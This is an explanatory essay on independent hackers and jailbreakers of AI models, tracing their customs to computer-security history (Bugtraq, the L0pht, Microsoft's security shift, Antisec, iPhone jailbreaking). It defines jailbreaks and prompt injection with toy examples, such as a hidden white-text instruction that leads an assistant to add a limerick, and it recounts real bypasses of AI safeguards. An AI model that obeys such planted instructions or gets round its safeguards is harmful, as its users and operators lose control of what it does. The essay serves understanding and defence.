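# Independent hackers of AI systems and their forerunners in computer security

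## What red-teaming, hacking and jailbreaking mean

Independent hackers of AI systems look for ways to make those systems misbehave but don't work for the companies that build them. Some do it as a hobby, and others compete for prizes, charge by the hour or publish their results as academic research. The practice took off after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave anyone with a web browser access to a capable language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next). The newcomers took most of their customs from computer security, where outsiders have probed other people's systems and reported the weaknesses since at least the 1980s. They also took its vocabulary, though several words changed meaning.

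### Red teams, from war games to chatbots

Strictly, a red team is a group that an organisation asks to attack its own system or plan to learn where it fails. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) instead derives the term from the standard symbols that NATO and US forces draw on maps. Red was also the Soviet Union's colour. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military, were playing political-military games by the mid-1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes one of these, the "Cold War Game", which universities and the State Department later used as a model. The term "red team" seems to be slightly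 more recent. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date its formal military use to the 1960s, when a red team modelled Soviet behaviour and a blue team represented the United States.

Red-team exercises are supposed to keep planners from accepting their own plans uncritically, so the red team needs some independence from them. A US military doctrine note quoted in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* calls for red teams to be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff whose work they check. This separation is hard to achieve because whoever commissions the red team usually also controls the exercise. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) describes a 2002 simulation, the most ambitious and costly in American military history, in which the red team discovered that the script guaranteed a US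 victory.

Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, pioneered red teams that tested classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same work. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards body, currently defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. A security red team works under written rules of engagement that specify which machines are off limits, and without this authorisation it would be committing a crime.

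The term "red-teaming" took on a looser meaning when AI companies adopted it. Majumdar and colleagues observe that in November 2022 few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Within a year, President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned it eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order, which President Trump has since revoked, did not specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them, or what to do about the results.

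Red-teaming practice also varied. Feffer and colleagues compared six early exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some used hand-picked specialists with few limits on their time. Others used crowdworkers with limited time, and in some a language model generated the attacks. Under time pressure, some crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so the harder kinds may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming is useful as a "big-tent idea", but that it verges on security theatre when companies offer it to regulators as an answer to every risk.

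The term "red-teaming" covers at least two different jobs. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, separates security red-teaming, which tests whether an attacker could steal data or disable a system, from content red-teaming, which tests whether someone could get a large language model (LLM) to write something it should not. So people can use the term for both a planned attack on a bank's AI assistant and an afternoon of asking a chatbot rude questions.

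Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want security and AI red-teaming to merge, because a real attacker goes for the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI. They point to a review of 69 papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams. No paper in the security group described an attack on an AI component, and none in the AI group described the early steps that are routine for security teams, such as agreeing the scope and scanning the system. Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI companies kept the attacks but dropped the older red teams' practice of questioning the plan, which would include asking whether the job needed an AI system at all.

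On the strict definition, though, a hobbyist who breaks a chatbot at home is not a red team of any sort. Nobody asked.

### Hackers

"Hacker" fits the hobbyist better, but the word has two meanings. The older one arose in university computer labs around 1960 and describes a skilled tinkerer who enjoys making a machine do something its designers never planned. In the 1980s newspapers began using the word for people who break into other people's computers, and that became its usual meaning for most of the public. Here "hacker" has the older meaning, and "intruder" means someone who breaks in to steal or do damage. The older meaning applies whether or not the tinkering is legal or welcome, which is useful because with AI systems that is often unclear. It also covers the range of people who do this, from security professionals to the hobbyists and artists whom NVIDIA's researchers and their academic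 colleagues interviewed for a study of the practice.

### Why ordinary language is enough

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Developers run huge amounts of text through it, from books, websites and computer code, and adjust the parameters each time the prediction is wrong. After enough rounds, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, including a recipe for poison, because training at this stage does not separate harmful text from harmless text such as a chemistry lesson.

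In a second phase, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They train the model on examples of good answers. People or other models then rate the answers it produces, and the developers adjust the model's numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. They also teach it to refuse in this phase, by including requests it should turn down and rewarding it for declining.

Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, meaning anything a maker adds to stop a model from producing forbidden output. It changes what the model tends to do but does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier, so companies add other layers. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and after-the-fact monitoring. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks inputs and outputs and blocks any it scores as dangerous.

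Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that lets fewer harmful ones through. In June 2026 it trained a new classifier against one reported method of getting round Claude Fable 5's safeguards. By the company's own figures, the classifier stopped that method in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless coding work than before.

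An attack on conventional software usually needs code or carefully malformed data, but a language model takes its instructions in English. The developer's rules, the user's question and any document the user pastes in all reach the model as one run of text, and refusal training teaches it habits for continuing that text. Anyone who can write can try another wording. NVIDIA points out that text can be rearranged endlessly, so testing a model against a fixed list of known attacks can expose weaknesses but can never show that the model is secure, because its maker may have trained it against the list. When a wording works, even the people who built the model often can't tell why. Attackers therefore rely on trial and error, which requires few resources and no programming.

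### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a film studio trains a chatbot never to give away endings. A fan asks it for a bedtime story about the characters in the studio's new film, and the chatbot tells one that ends the same way the film does. The fan has jailbroken the chatbot by getting it to break the studio's rule.

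In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a woman asks her assistant to summarise a web page where the owner has hidden an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI to finish with a limerick about otters. The assistant adds the limerick to her summary. An attacker could do more harm this way if the assistant had access to her e-mail.

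Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using his term when they meant jailbreaking. His test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. This is slightly wider than the definition above, since the untrusted text may come from the user.

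People still use the terms inconsistently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that two catalogues of attacks that security teams rely on, OWASP's and MITRE's, both classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) recalls holding the same view until an online conversation changed his mind. The distinction matters because the two call for different defences. A model can learn to decline requests that are bad in themselves, but that doesn't help with the limerick, which is a problem only because of who asked for it.

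Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. The bedtime-story trick is a narrow jailbreak if it works only for film endings. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. For example, a single opening paragraph might get the studio's chatbot to reveal endings, casting secrets and the answers to the fan-club quiz.

A jailbreak is "universal" only relative to some list of forbidden things. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the word means a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", so a jailbreak could qualify without working on, for instance, questions about weapons chemistry. Universality is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks scores breadth by how many distinct targets or tasks one technique works on, with no natural line between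 narrow and universal. So when a company announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, the claim depends partly on where the company drew the line. Willison (2026) responded to such an announcement from Anthropic by asking whether the company had ever dealt with a family of attacks that researchers published in 2023 and called universal, though he thought its later work on classifiers was relevant.

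People can disagree about whether a jailbreak took place. Within days of Fable 5's release, a security researcher claimed to have broken its safety controls. Anthropic answered that the demonstration had not bypassed the model's classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. By the definition used here, that answer is incomplete. Refusal training is also a safeguard, and getting past it counts as a jailbreak if the output was something the safeguards exist to prevent. But the maker decides what the safeguards exist to prevent, so it has a good deal of say over what counts as a jailbreak.

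### Four kinds of tester

Testers differ in how closely they are tied to the company that makes the system. The closest are the company's own employees. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the work of Microsoft's internal team, which has tested more than a hundred of the company's products. Employees can start testing before release and see things no outsider sees, but their employer decides how much of what they find to make public.

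Hired outsiders work under contract. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) include staff of outsourcing firms that test generative AI systems built elsewhere. The crowdworkers in the early exercises, whom companies paid by the hour, were also hired outsiders.

An admitted evaluator tests a system with access that its maker grants, often before release, but is not on the maker's payroll. Most are government bodies. Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, later tested both the old and new safeguards. Admitted evaluators answer to someone other than the maker but depend on it for access.

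Independent testers who work uninvited have the same access as ordinary customers and don't wait for permission. They can choose any target and publish at will, at some legal risk. The line between invited and uninvited testers is not sharp, because companies now ask strangers for reports. Anthropic, for example, has opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which outside researchers report weaknesses to companies.

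Whether a hobbyist who accepts a prize counts as independent depends less on the money than on who chose the question and whether she may publish the answer. If she broke a chatbot for fun and the money arrived afterwards with no conditions, she was an uninvited independent throughout, because she chose the target and could have published. In a contest, the organiser picks the target, defines what counts as a break and may require silence about the method. While the contest runs, she is doing a hired outsider's job, except that she earns nothing unless she succeeds.

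Researchers who work for a rival company are even harder to classify. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which led the US government to restrict the model and Anthropic to suspend it for more than two weeks. Anthropic did not employ the researchers, and nothing in its account suggests that it directed them, so by the definition they were independent. But the label fits them poorly, because Amazon builds competing models, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and belongs to Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for partners in defensive security. Amazon also had access to officials that few hobbyists could get. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently went to Anthropic first, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with US officials, reportedly as part of a broader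 worry about advanced models.

A tester who is independent of the maker may still have a stake in the result, so a full description of a tester has to include who else is paying. A stake does not make a finding false. Anthropic treated the bypass as real and trained a classifier to block it, but the company, which had its own stake in the judgement, argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

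## How computer hackers became security professionals

People were probing other people's systems without permission before most of them had access to a computer. In the 1960s and 1970s, hobbyists who called themselves phone phreaks explored the American telephone network, partly to make free calls and partly to see how it worked. Routing commands were sent as audible tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so anyone who could produce the right tones could control how the network routed calls. A toy whistle from boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal happened to produce one of them. Language models similarly receive commands and conversation through the same channel.

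In the 1980s much of this activity moved to bulletin boards, computers that people dialled into by modem to leave messages and files. *Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes hackers swapping tips there on breaking into other machines. Some joined secret societies that competed to control more computers, and system administrators lurked on the same boards to learn what to defend against. Few of the hackers could expect their hacking to lead to a job. In 1983 a group of young men from Milwaukee got into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and newspapers began to present hackers as a threat to business. Congress passed a law against computer crime in 1986.

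In May 1990 the US Secret Service searched homes in more than a dozen cities as part of Operation Sundevil. In 1991 the FBI caught Kevin Poulsen, who had taken over a Los Angeles radio station's phone lines to make sure he was the caller who won a Porsche. Ten years later Poulsen was covering hackers as a reporter for the website SecurityFocus, and several of the people he wrote about held senior posts in security companies.

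In *Wearing Many Hats*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Goerzen and Coleman explain this change by what hackers did in the 1990s. They argue that hackers gained legitimacy by establishing a practice of publishing vulnerabilities openly and by remaking their image through stunts, work with journalists and the language of black, white and grey hats. Their evidence is dozens of interviews and archives of hackers' writing from the time. Some of the interviewees took part in the campaigns they describe, which gives them a reason to remember those campaigns as decisive. The archives show what hackers wrote, but not what changed minds inside the companies.

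One participant, writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog, thought the two had captured the period well. He objected only to their claim that other people took up the problems of surveillance and the targeting of activists later. The cypherpunks, who built and campaigned for encryption tools, were working on both in the mid-1990s, and many of them were also hackers.

### Bugtraq

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public e-mail list, on 5 November 1993. Subscribers could describe a vulnerability in full, even if the software's maker had not fixed it. Until then, the main public source of warnings had been the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which turned reports into advisories and sometimes removed information. An administrator might learn from an advisory that a program was dangerous, but not how to tell whether her own copy was affected.

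The difference was clear from the first archived post. *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's report, recounts that the hacker Peter Shipley wrote about a problem CERT had just covered. A mathematician at the University of Florida thanked him for giving exactly the information he wanted, "without a bunch of legal noise".

Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers in the underground often knew about a hole already, and that publishing it let administrators check their own machines and pressured the maker to fix it. Opponents answered that publication gave the method to attackers who did not yet have it, and that pressuring a company this way amounted to extortion. Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq from 1996 to 2001, said in an October 2000 interview, now in the University of Fribourg's online archive of hacker documents, that software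 makers would take security seriously only when their customers did. His view implies that publication worked mainly by alarming customers.

Bugtraq also put the underground in contact with the establishment, and Goerzen and Coleman call the list a "trading zone" between the two. People at NASA and at MITRE, a research contractor to the US government, wrote in and got answers from people at addresses such as crimelab.com. Contributors needed no degree or employer to take part, and readers who ran the software could check contributors' claims. On the list, a hacker could become a "security researcher", a term that left out how he had learned the trade. As paid work appeared, some contributors replaced their handles with their own names so they could take credit for their discoveries when they looked for a job.

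Chasin introduced moderation to the list in June 1995, complaining of the noise. Moderators later also kept out stolen credit-card numbers and exploit code with hidden traps. The list grew from about 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 to over 40,000 in February 2000.

### The campaign against Microsoft

Hackers criticised Microsoft more than any other company in the 1990s. Its software ran on most personal computers, and it was selling a newer system, Windows NT, to businesses as a safer alternative to Unix. At first the complaints were mostly technical, but one contributor to Bugtraq in 1995 called the encryption in Windows 95 a "Bad Joke" and suggested going to the mass media. By 1997 Windows NT alone had enough known flaws that a consultant, Russ Cooper, started a separate list called NTBugtraq.

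In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw, since the tool worked only for someone who already had an administrator's access. The tool did require that access, but users expect their passwords to stay secret even from someone who has the scrambled list. The L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a group named after the Boston loft where its members kept their equipment, soon showed how weak the scrambling was by writing a program that recovered the passwords themselves. The program took days, and sometimes hours, to do what its members later said experts had expected to take thousands of years.

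The group's slogan was "making the theoretical practical". Companies often dismissed reported flaws as theoretical, but a working program that exploited one was hard to dismiss, especially when people with no technical skill could run it. Such programs were dangerous for the same reason. In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let its user control a Windows machine remotely, with or without the owner's consent. When Microsoft criticized the release, a member who used the name Deth Veggie wrote that the public could decide "which one of us looks better in black", treating the dispute as a contest of reputations that the group had some hope of winning.

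In the summer of 1997, some Microsoft employees met three of the company's loudest critics in Las Vegas, between the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON. One of the three, Yobie Benjamin, called the meeting a good first effort. Another, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the L0pht, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes: "They were so not getting it." Carl Karanan, the marketing director for Windows NT, told a trade paper that month that hackers "do a service". Within a couple of weeks, the L0pht posted a long, insulting message about Windows NT to several mailing lists, along with details of a new version of its password program.

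Goerzen and Coleman concede that none of this had much effect at first. Companies kept denying responsibility and blaming the people who reported the flaws.

### Hats and senators

Hackers also had to persuade people who would never read Bugtraq. The public knew the word "hacker" from reports of break-ins, so hackers distinguished themselves with hat labels, which recall the heroes and villains of old westerns. A black hat broke the law or kept his methods secret for use in attacks. A white hat helped owners secure their systems, and a grey hat probed systems without permission but published what he found. The labels let someone admit to being a hacker while denying being a criminal. The Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* (2021), a summary of a talk on the study, describes the grey-hat label as one of the main ways hackers got people to listen, along with sensational tools and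 contact with journalists.

Journalists adopted the terms, sometimes with suspicion. The Los Angeles Times called the white hat a disguise in the title of its profile of the L0pht, *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers*.

The best-known public appearance came on 19 May 1998, when seven members of the L0pht testified before a US Senate committee under their handles. The hearing's transcript, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1998), shows that they described security flaws and gave economic reasons why companies left them unfixed. Mudge said that companies often improved their software only after the L0pht publicized a problem, because ignoring it was cheaper. Weld Pond (Chris Wysopal) said that some makers gave fixes privately to customers who complained and told nobody else. The group wanted the law to hold companies liable for insecure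 products, as it did carmakers.

The press instead remembered Mudge's answer when he was asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. He replied that one of them could do it. CBS News reported that security experts thought the group's boasts might be hyperbole, but whether they were mattered little to the hackers' standing. Senator John Glenn, who had opened the morning by listing malicious hackers and bored teenagers among the threats to the country, later told the L0pht, "I look at you guys as the white hats in this whole thing."

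The hearing had less effect on policy. Twenty years later, the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, judged that government and industry had often only partly addressed the risks raised there.

### From the L0pht to @stake

In 1998 all seven members of the L0pht had day jobs and paid for their own equipment. When money ran short they took consulting work, but Mudge told the senators that many companies were too scared to talk to them. In 2000 the group merged with @stake, a new security firm that advertised that it employed hackers. Fisher (2025), who compiled an oral history of the L0pht, writes that the group had once attracted the attention of law-enforcement agencies and now attracted that of venture capitalists instead.

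The timing owed a lot to luck. Investors were putting money into almost anything connected with the internet, and companies were spending heavily to prepare their computers for the year 2000. Both sources dried up soon afterwards, but the government also wanted security experts after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers were among those who benefited because of the earlier campaigns, without which officials and executives might not have regarded them as credible experts. This is plausible but hard to test, because employers short of skilled people might have hired hackers whatever their image. The new profession also drew in people such as Katie Moussouris and Window Snyder, who had never been fully at home in the 1990s underground and went on to build programmes inside companies and government for working with hackers.

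A paid job could change a hacker's views on publishing flaws, or at least whom he sided with. Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* that @stake and four other security firms had joined Microsoft in November 2001 in a plan to withhold the details of new flaws for 30 days. Wysopal, by then @stake's director of research, was the plan's chief architect. Christopher Klaus, founder of Internet Security Systems, also supported it, though in 1994 he had written to Bugtraq with evidence of how well the list worked.

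Wysopal said he wanted equally strict standards for makers. Levy called the plan an "information cartel", because members could still share the details with one another and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Levy also had an interest, as chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, which published Poulsen's article. In August 2002 the antivirus firm Symantec bought SecurityFocus, and Levy in turn faced accusations of selling out. A month earlier, people who thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse had started an unmoderated rival called Full Disclosure.

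### What Microsoft changed, and why

Microsoft had a small security response team before 2002, but a former member, writing in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), recalls that security was a low priority. In 2001 the company set up the Secure Windows Initiative, a group that helped developers make individual features safer. The group was too small for the job, so two people involved wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*. Late that year Microsoft halted work on its .NET software to train the developers and look for flaws.

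On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to every Microsoft employee that security was now the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted the memo in full. When developers had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, pointed out that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top.

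Microsoft planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development for security training in February 2002, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times. In March its chief technology officer, Craig Mundie, said that security would take precedence even over compatibility with older software, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Priority No. 1* (2002). In 2003 the company gathered its security fixes into a regular release, which became known as Patch Tuesday. In 2005 it held the first BlueHat conference, where outside researchers spoke directly to the engineers whose products they had broken. Window Snyder, whom Microsoft had hired after she worked at @stake, hosted the conference. A member of the L0pht described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them".

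Hackers were only partly responsible for this. Microsoft's own histories attribute it mostly to malicious software that spread across the internet and damaged its customers' machines. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names the "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda attacks. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, who co-wrote the book, recalls that Code Red and Nimda led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server. Gates himself, who did not mention hackers, cited viruses and the September attacks and warned that people would not use Microsoft's new products unless they trusted them.

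Microsoft has reasons to leave its critics out of its own history, but the timing also suggests that the worms did more than the hackers to prompt the memo. Hackers had been shaming the company since the mid-1990s, and the memo came four months after Nimda. The worms can't explain everything, though, because the Secure Windows Initiative was under way in the spring of 2001, before Code Red and Nimda.

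The worms' influence is also difficult to separate from the hackers'. Code Red spread through a hole in Microsoft's web server that eEye Digital Security, a firm of independent-minded researchers, had found and announced about a month earlier. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's response centre, blamed the worms of 2001 on "information anarchy", his term for full disclosure. If Culp was right, the people who published flaws deserve more credit for the memo than Gates gave them, though few would want credit for helping to cause the worms. If he was wrong, and the worms' authors would have found the holes anyway, hackers had at least been warning about the right problem.

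Customers mattered because they could take their business elsewhere. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an analyst who was surprised that Microsoft was only then hearing complaints that users had been making loudly for some time. Hackers had given some of those users evidence. The Register's writer noted that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get Microsoft to make one simple safety change to Outlook, its e-mail program.

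Regulators played a smaller part. The Los Angeles Times' *Gates Urges Top Priority for Product Security* (2002) lists national politicians among Microsoft's critics, but the liability that the L0pht had asked for at a 1998 hearing did not become law. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who also testified there, had advised caution about laws that set security standards.

On this evidence, worms and worried customers best explain why Microsoft acted in January 2002. Hackers had more influence on what it did next, because they had already found the kinds of flaw it needed to look for, and some were available for hire. Many other companies were less prepared. According to a note in the University of Fribourg archive, in 2002 most companies whose product flaws appeared on the Full Disclosure list had no established way to respond, and some didn't even have an e-mail address for reports.

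### The hackers who wanted secrecy

Some hackers did not want to be respectable. Around the turn of the century, a loose underground movement called Antisec, for "anti-security", formed to oppose full disclosure. Its best argument was that publishing an exploit gives attackers an advantage even when a fix is available. An anonymous Anti Security policy, online by 2001, gave the example of a hacker who gives a company five days' notice, waits for a fix and then posts a working exploit. Defenders then have to install the fix on every machine they run, while an attacker with little skill only has to download the exploit. The policy also claimed that far more of Bugtraq's readers were waiting for new tools than were patching their servers, and that people who posted there wanted fame and jobs, whatever they said about security.

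He therefore advised hackers to keep a flaw to themselves or within a small trusted group. He said that anyone who truly cared about security should tell only the maker, and that a hacker whose exploit leaked should warn the maker.

The charge about jobs was partly true, as some hackers admitted when they explained why they had begun to use their real names. Publishing flaws could still help users, since a researcher can improve software and her career at the same time. The argument about novices is harder to answer, at least where people are slow to install fixes. But the alternative, keeping a flaw secret, leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it, and they never learn that they need protection. The policy's author admitted that leaks happened much too often. In the best outcome he described, nobody told the maker and the flaw survived for years, doing little or no damage, which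 assumes that everyone in the trusted group behaved well.

Antisec and Microsoft agreed that full disclosure armed unskilled attackers. Microsoft wanted knowledge of vulnerabilities to go to software makers and selected partners instead, while Antisec wanted skilled hackers to keep it. Goerzen and Coleman call Antisec's outlook "technocratic, even aristocratic".

Others complained about the money without calling for secrecy. A contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list wrote in 2002 that hackers had built a shared pyramid of knowledge, which some of them then traded for cash. He wrote that companies had followed an old secret-service maxim, "kiss the hand you couldn't cut". The 30-day plan of 2001 gave this view some support. Security firms had built their names on published flaws, and several now proposed to share the newest details with paying clients first. The plan fits less well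 with Antisec's narrower claim that publication served the industry, because part of the industry was trying to limit publication.

Some in the movement also broke into the systems of white hats who worked for security firms, in a campaign called Project Mayhem. These break-ins were so frequent that professionals came to treat them as a rite of passage. WeLiveSecurity's *Orwell, double think and anti-sec* (2009) reported that in 2009 people using the movement's name replaced images on the hosting site ImageShack with a manifesto against full disclosure. A statement that RandallM (2009) forwarded to the Full Disclosure list that week accused white hats of frightening people into buying firewalls and antivirus software. By then the security profession was too well established for such attacks to slow its growth.

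### The iPhone jailbreakers

A later group of hackers had a different grievance, which was Apple's control over the iPhone. The first model, sold in 2007, tightly limited what owners could do with it, including which programs they could install. "Jailbreaking" the phone meant using a vulnerability in its software to remove those limits. People who broke the safeguards of AI models later borrowed the word.

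Unlike most of Bugtraq's contributors, the jailbreakers had a large public that wanted to use their results. People with no interest in security jailbroke their phones to change settings that Apple had locked or to install programs that Apple did not offer. Doing so carried a risk, since a hole that lets an owner take control of a phone may also let a stranger take control. Each public release also showed Apple which hole to close, so a jailbreaker who wanted to jailbreak next year's phone had a reason to keep some flaws secret, much as Antisec recommended.

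Nicholas Allegra, known online as Comex, is the best-known example of a hacker who became a security professional. According to Xataka, a Spanish technology site, he released the first public jailbreak for the iPhone 4 in 2010, when he was 18. It used a flaw in Apple's web browser, so owners could run it by visiting a web page. The next year he released another version, which also worked on the iPad 2, and other jailbreakers considered him years ahead of his rivals. Apple hired him as a remote intern in 2011. He left in 2012 because, he said, he had forgotten to answer an email offering to extend the job. He moved to Google in 2013.

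By then a hacker could embarrass a company and be working for it about a year later. But Apple hired Allegra without accepting what jailbreakers did, and it kept closing the holes they used. One internship is weak evidence about a whole community, but it does show that a company can hire a hacker for his skill and still reject his cause. Microsoft, by contrast, had both hired its critics and conceded that they were right about its security.

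### What made the change possible

The passage from the underground to the profession depended on several conditions, most of which hackers did not control:

- Outsiders had a public place to show detailed work, and strangers there judged it by whether it was correct.
- Other people could reproduce a flaw on their own copy of the software, and the maker could usually repair it with a patch.
- Makers had customers who suffered when the software failed and who could threaten to leave.
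- Hackers had a way to distinguish themselves from criminals that journalists and politicians were willing to repeat.
- The underground became riskier after the arrests, while open research offered a safer, though not entirely safe, way to use the same skills.
- Employers had money to spend on security and too few people who knew how to break things.
- Makers eventually appointed staff to receive reports and act on them. This came late, and was partly a result of the other conditions, but without it outsiders would have had little to do except go on shouting.

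## Who attacks AI models from outside, and why

Hackers in the 1990s had to build the places where they showed their work, but people who wanted to break chatbots could use Twitter and Reddit. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of its first users were already on those sites, and they posted screenshots of the model giving answers it was supposed to refuse. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) recall in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* that whenever a major technology company released a new language model, outsiders published its failures within hours.

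Early in 2023 Alex Albert opened Jailbreak Chat, a website where he gathered jailbreak prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could try a prompt, submit a new one and vote on how well each worked. Fortune (2023) reported that Albert also wrote a newsletter with several thousand followers, and that jailbreakers included tech workers, academics and large numbers of anonymous Reddit users. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game.

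Bigger groups followed. In May 2023 a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter, and later as Pliny the Liberator, started a server called BASI PROMPT1NG on the chat service Discord. It had 40,000 members, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 podcast interview by Latent Space. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had over 229,000 users when Reddit closed it in December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). At the time, X (formerly Twitter) was changing its rules to make jailbreaking punishable.

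These figures are better evidence of the demand for jailbreaks than of the number of people who can write them. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed in the first winter thought the scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who met in group chats and riffed on one another's ideas. Most members of a forum with 229,000 users presumably came to copy jailbreaks that such people had written.

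A newcomer can easily join in by copying a posted prompt, changing it and posting the result. Earning a reputation is harder, and speed helps. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Pliny posted a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, about four hours after the company presented the model. Anyone with an account could paste in the prompt and check it. A screenshot is weaker evidence, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An interviewee described people who regenerate an answer many times, get something toxic in 12 tries out of 100 and call the model 12% toxic. Someone who posts only one of those 12 answers has shown that the failure is possible, but not that it is common.

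### What the first jailbreakers told researchers

Inie and colleagues began their study before the activity had an agreed name. In December 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed 28 people by video, recording nearly 27 hours. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions of how to break language models, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They invited interviewees to share their screens and attack a model live, because people can often show a skill that they can't describe. One interviewee joined the research team to help analyse the transcripts.

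The researchers used grounded theory, a method that starts without a hypothesis. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags and built their description from the groups. They interviewed 28 people, ending when new interviews had largely stopped changing the groups. The method suits a subject nobody has described, but it can't show how common a motive is, and the researchers chose not to give exact counts for most findings.

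The interviewees included employees of Microsoft and Google, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They also included Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". Eight interviewees had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest education. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not, and only four agreed to talk. The researchers suggest that men show more interest in tinkering with technology, but the refusals also partly explain the imbalance.

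Asked what they called the activity, six people said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and only two said jailbreaking. Others offered alchemy, scrying and spellcasting. The researchers themselves settled on "LLM red teaming", though most of these people were not a red team in the strict sense. They justified the name with five traits:

- The activity seeks limits. One interviewee said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, and red teaming means getting it to do something you want that its creators did not.
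- The attackers mean no harm.
- They work by hand, writing and rewriting prompts themselves.
- They work as a team in effect, even when they don't belong to one. They borrow one another's prompts and take care over credit. One man, whose blog post had collected many examples, worried that the interviewers thought he had invented them.
- They have an "alchemist mindset", meaning that they mix things without knowing why a mixture works. One interviewee liked calling prompts spells and models demons because the joke kept him from believing his own theories.

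The study also catalogues 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Many of the techniques had stopped working on popular models by the time the study's final version appeared, partly because their inventors had shared them where the companies could read them.

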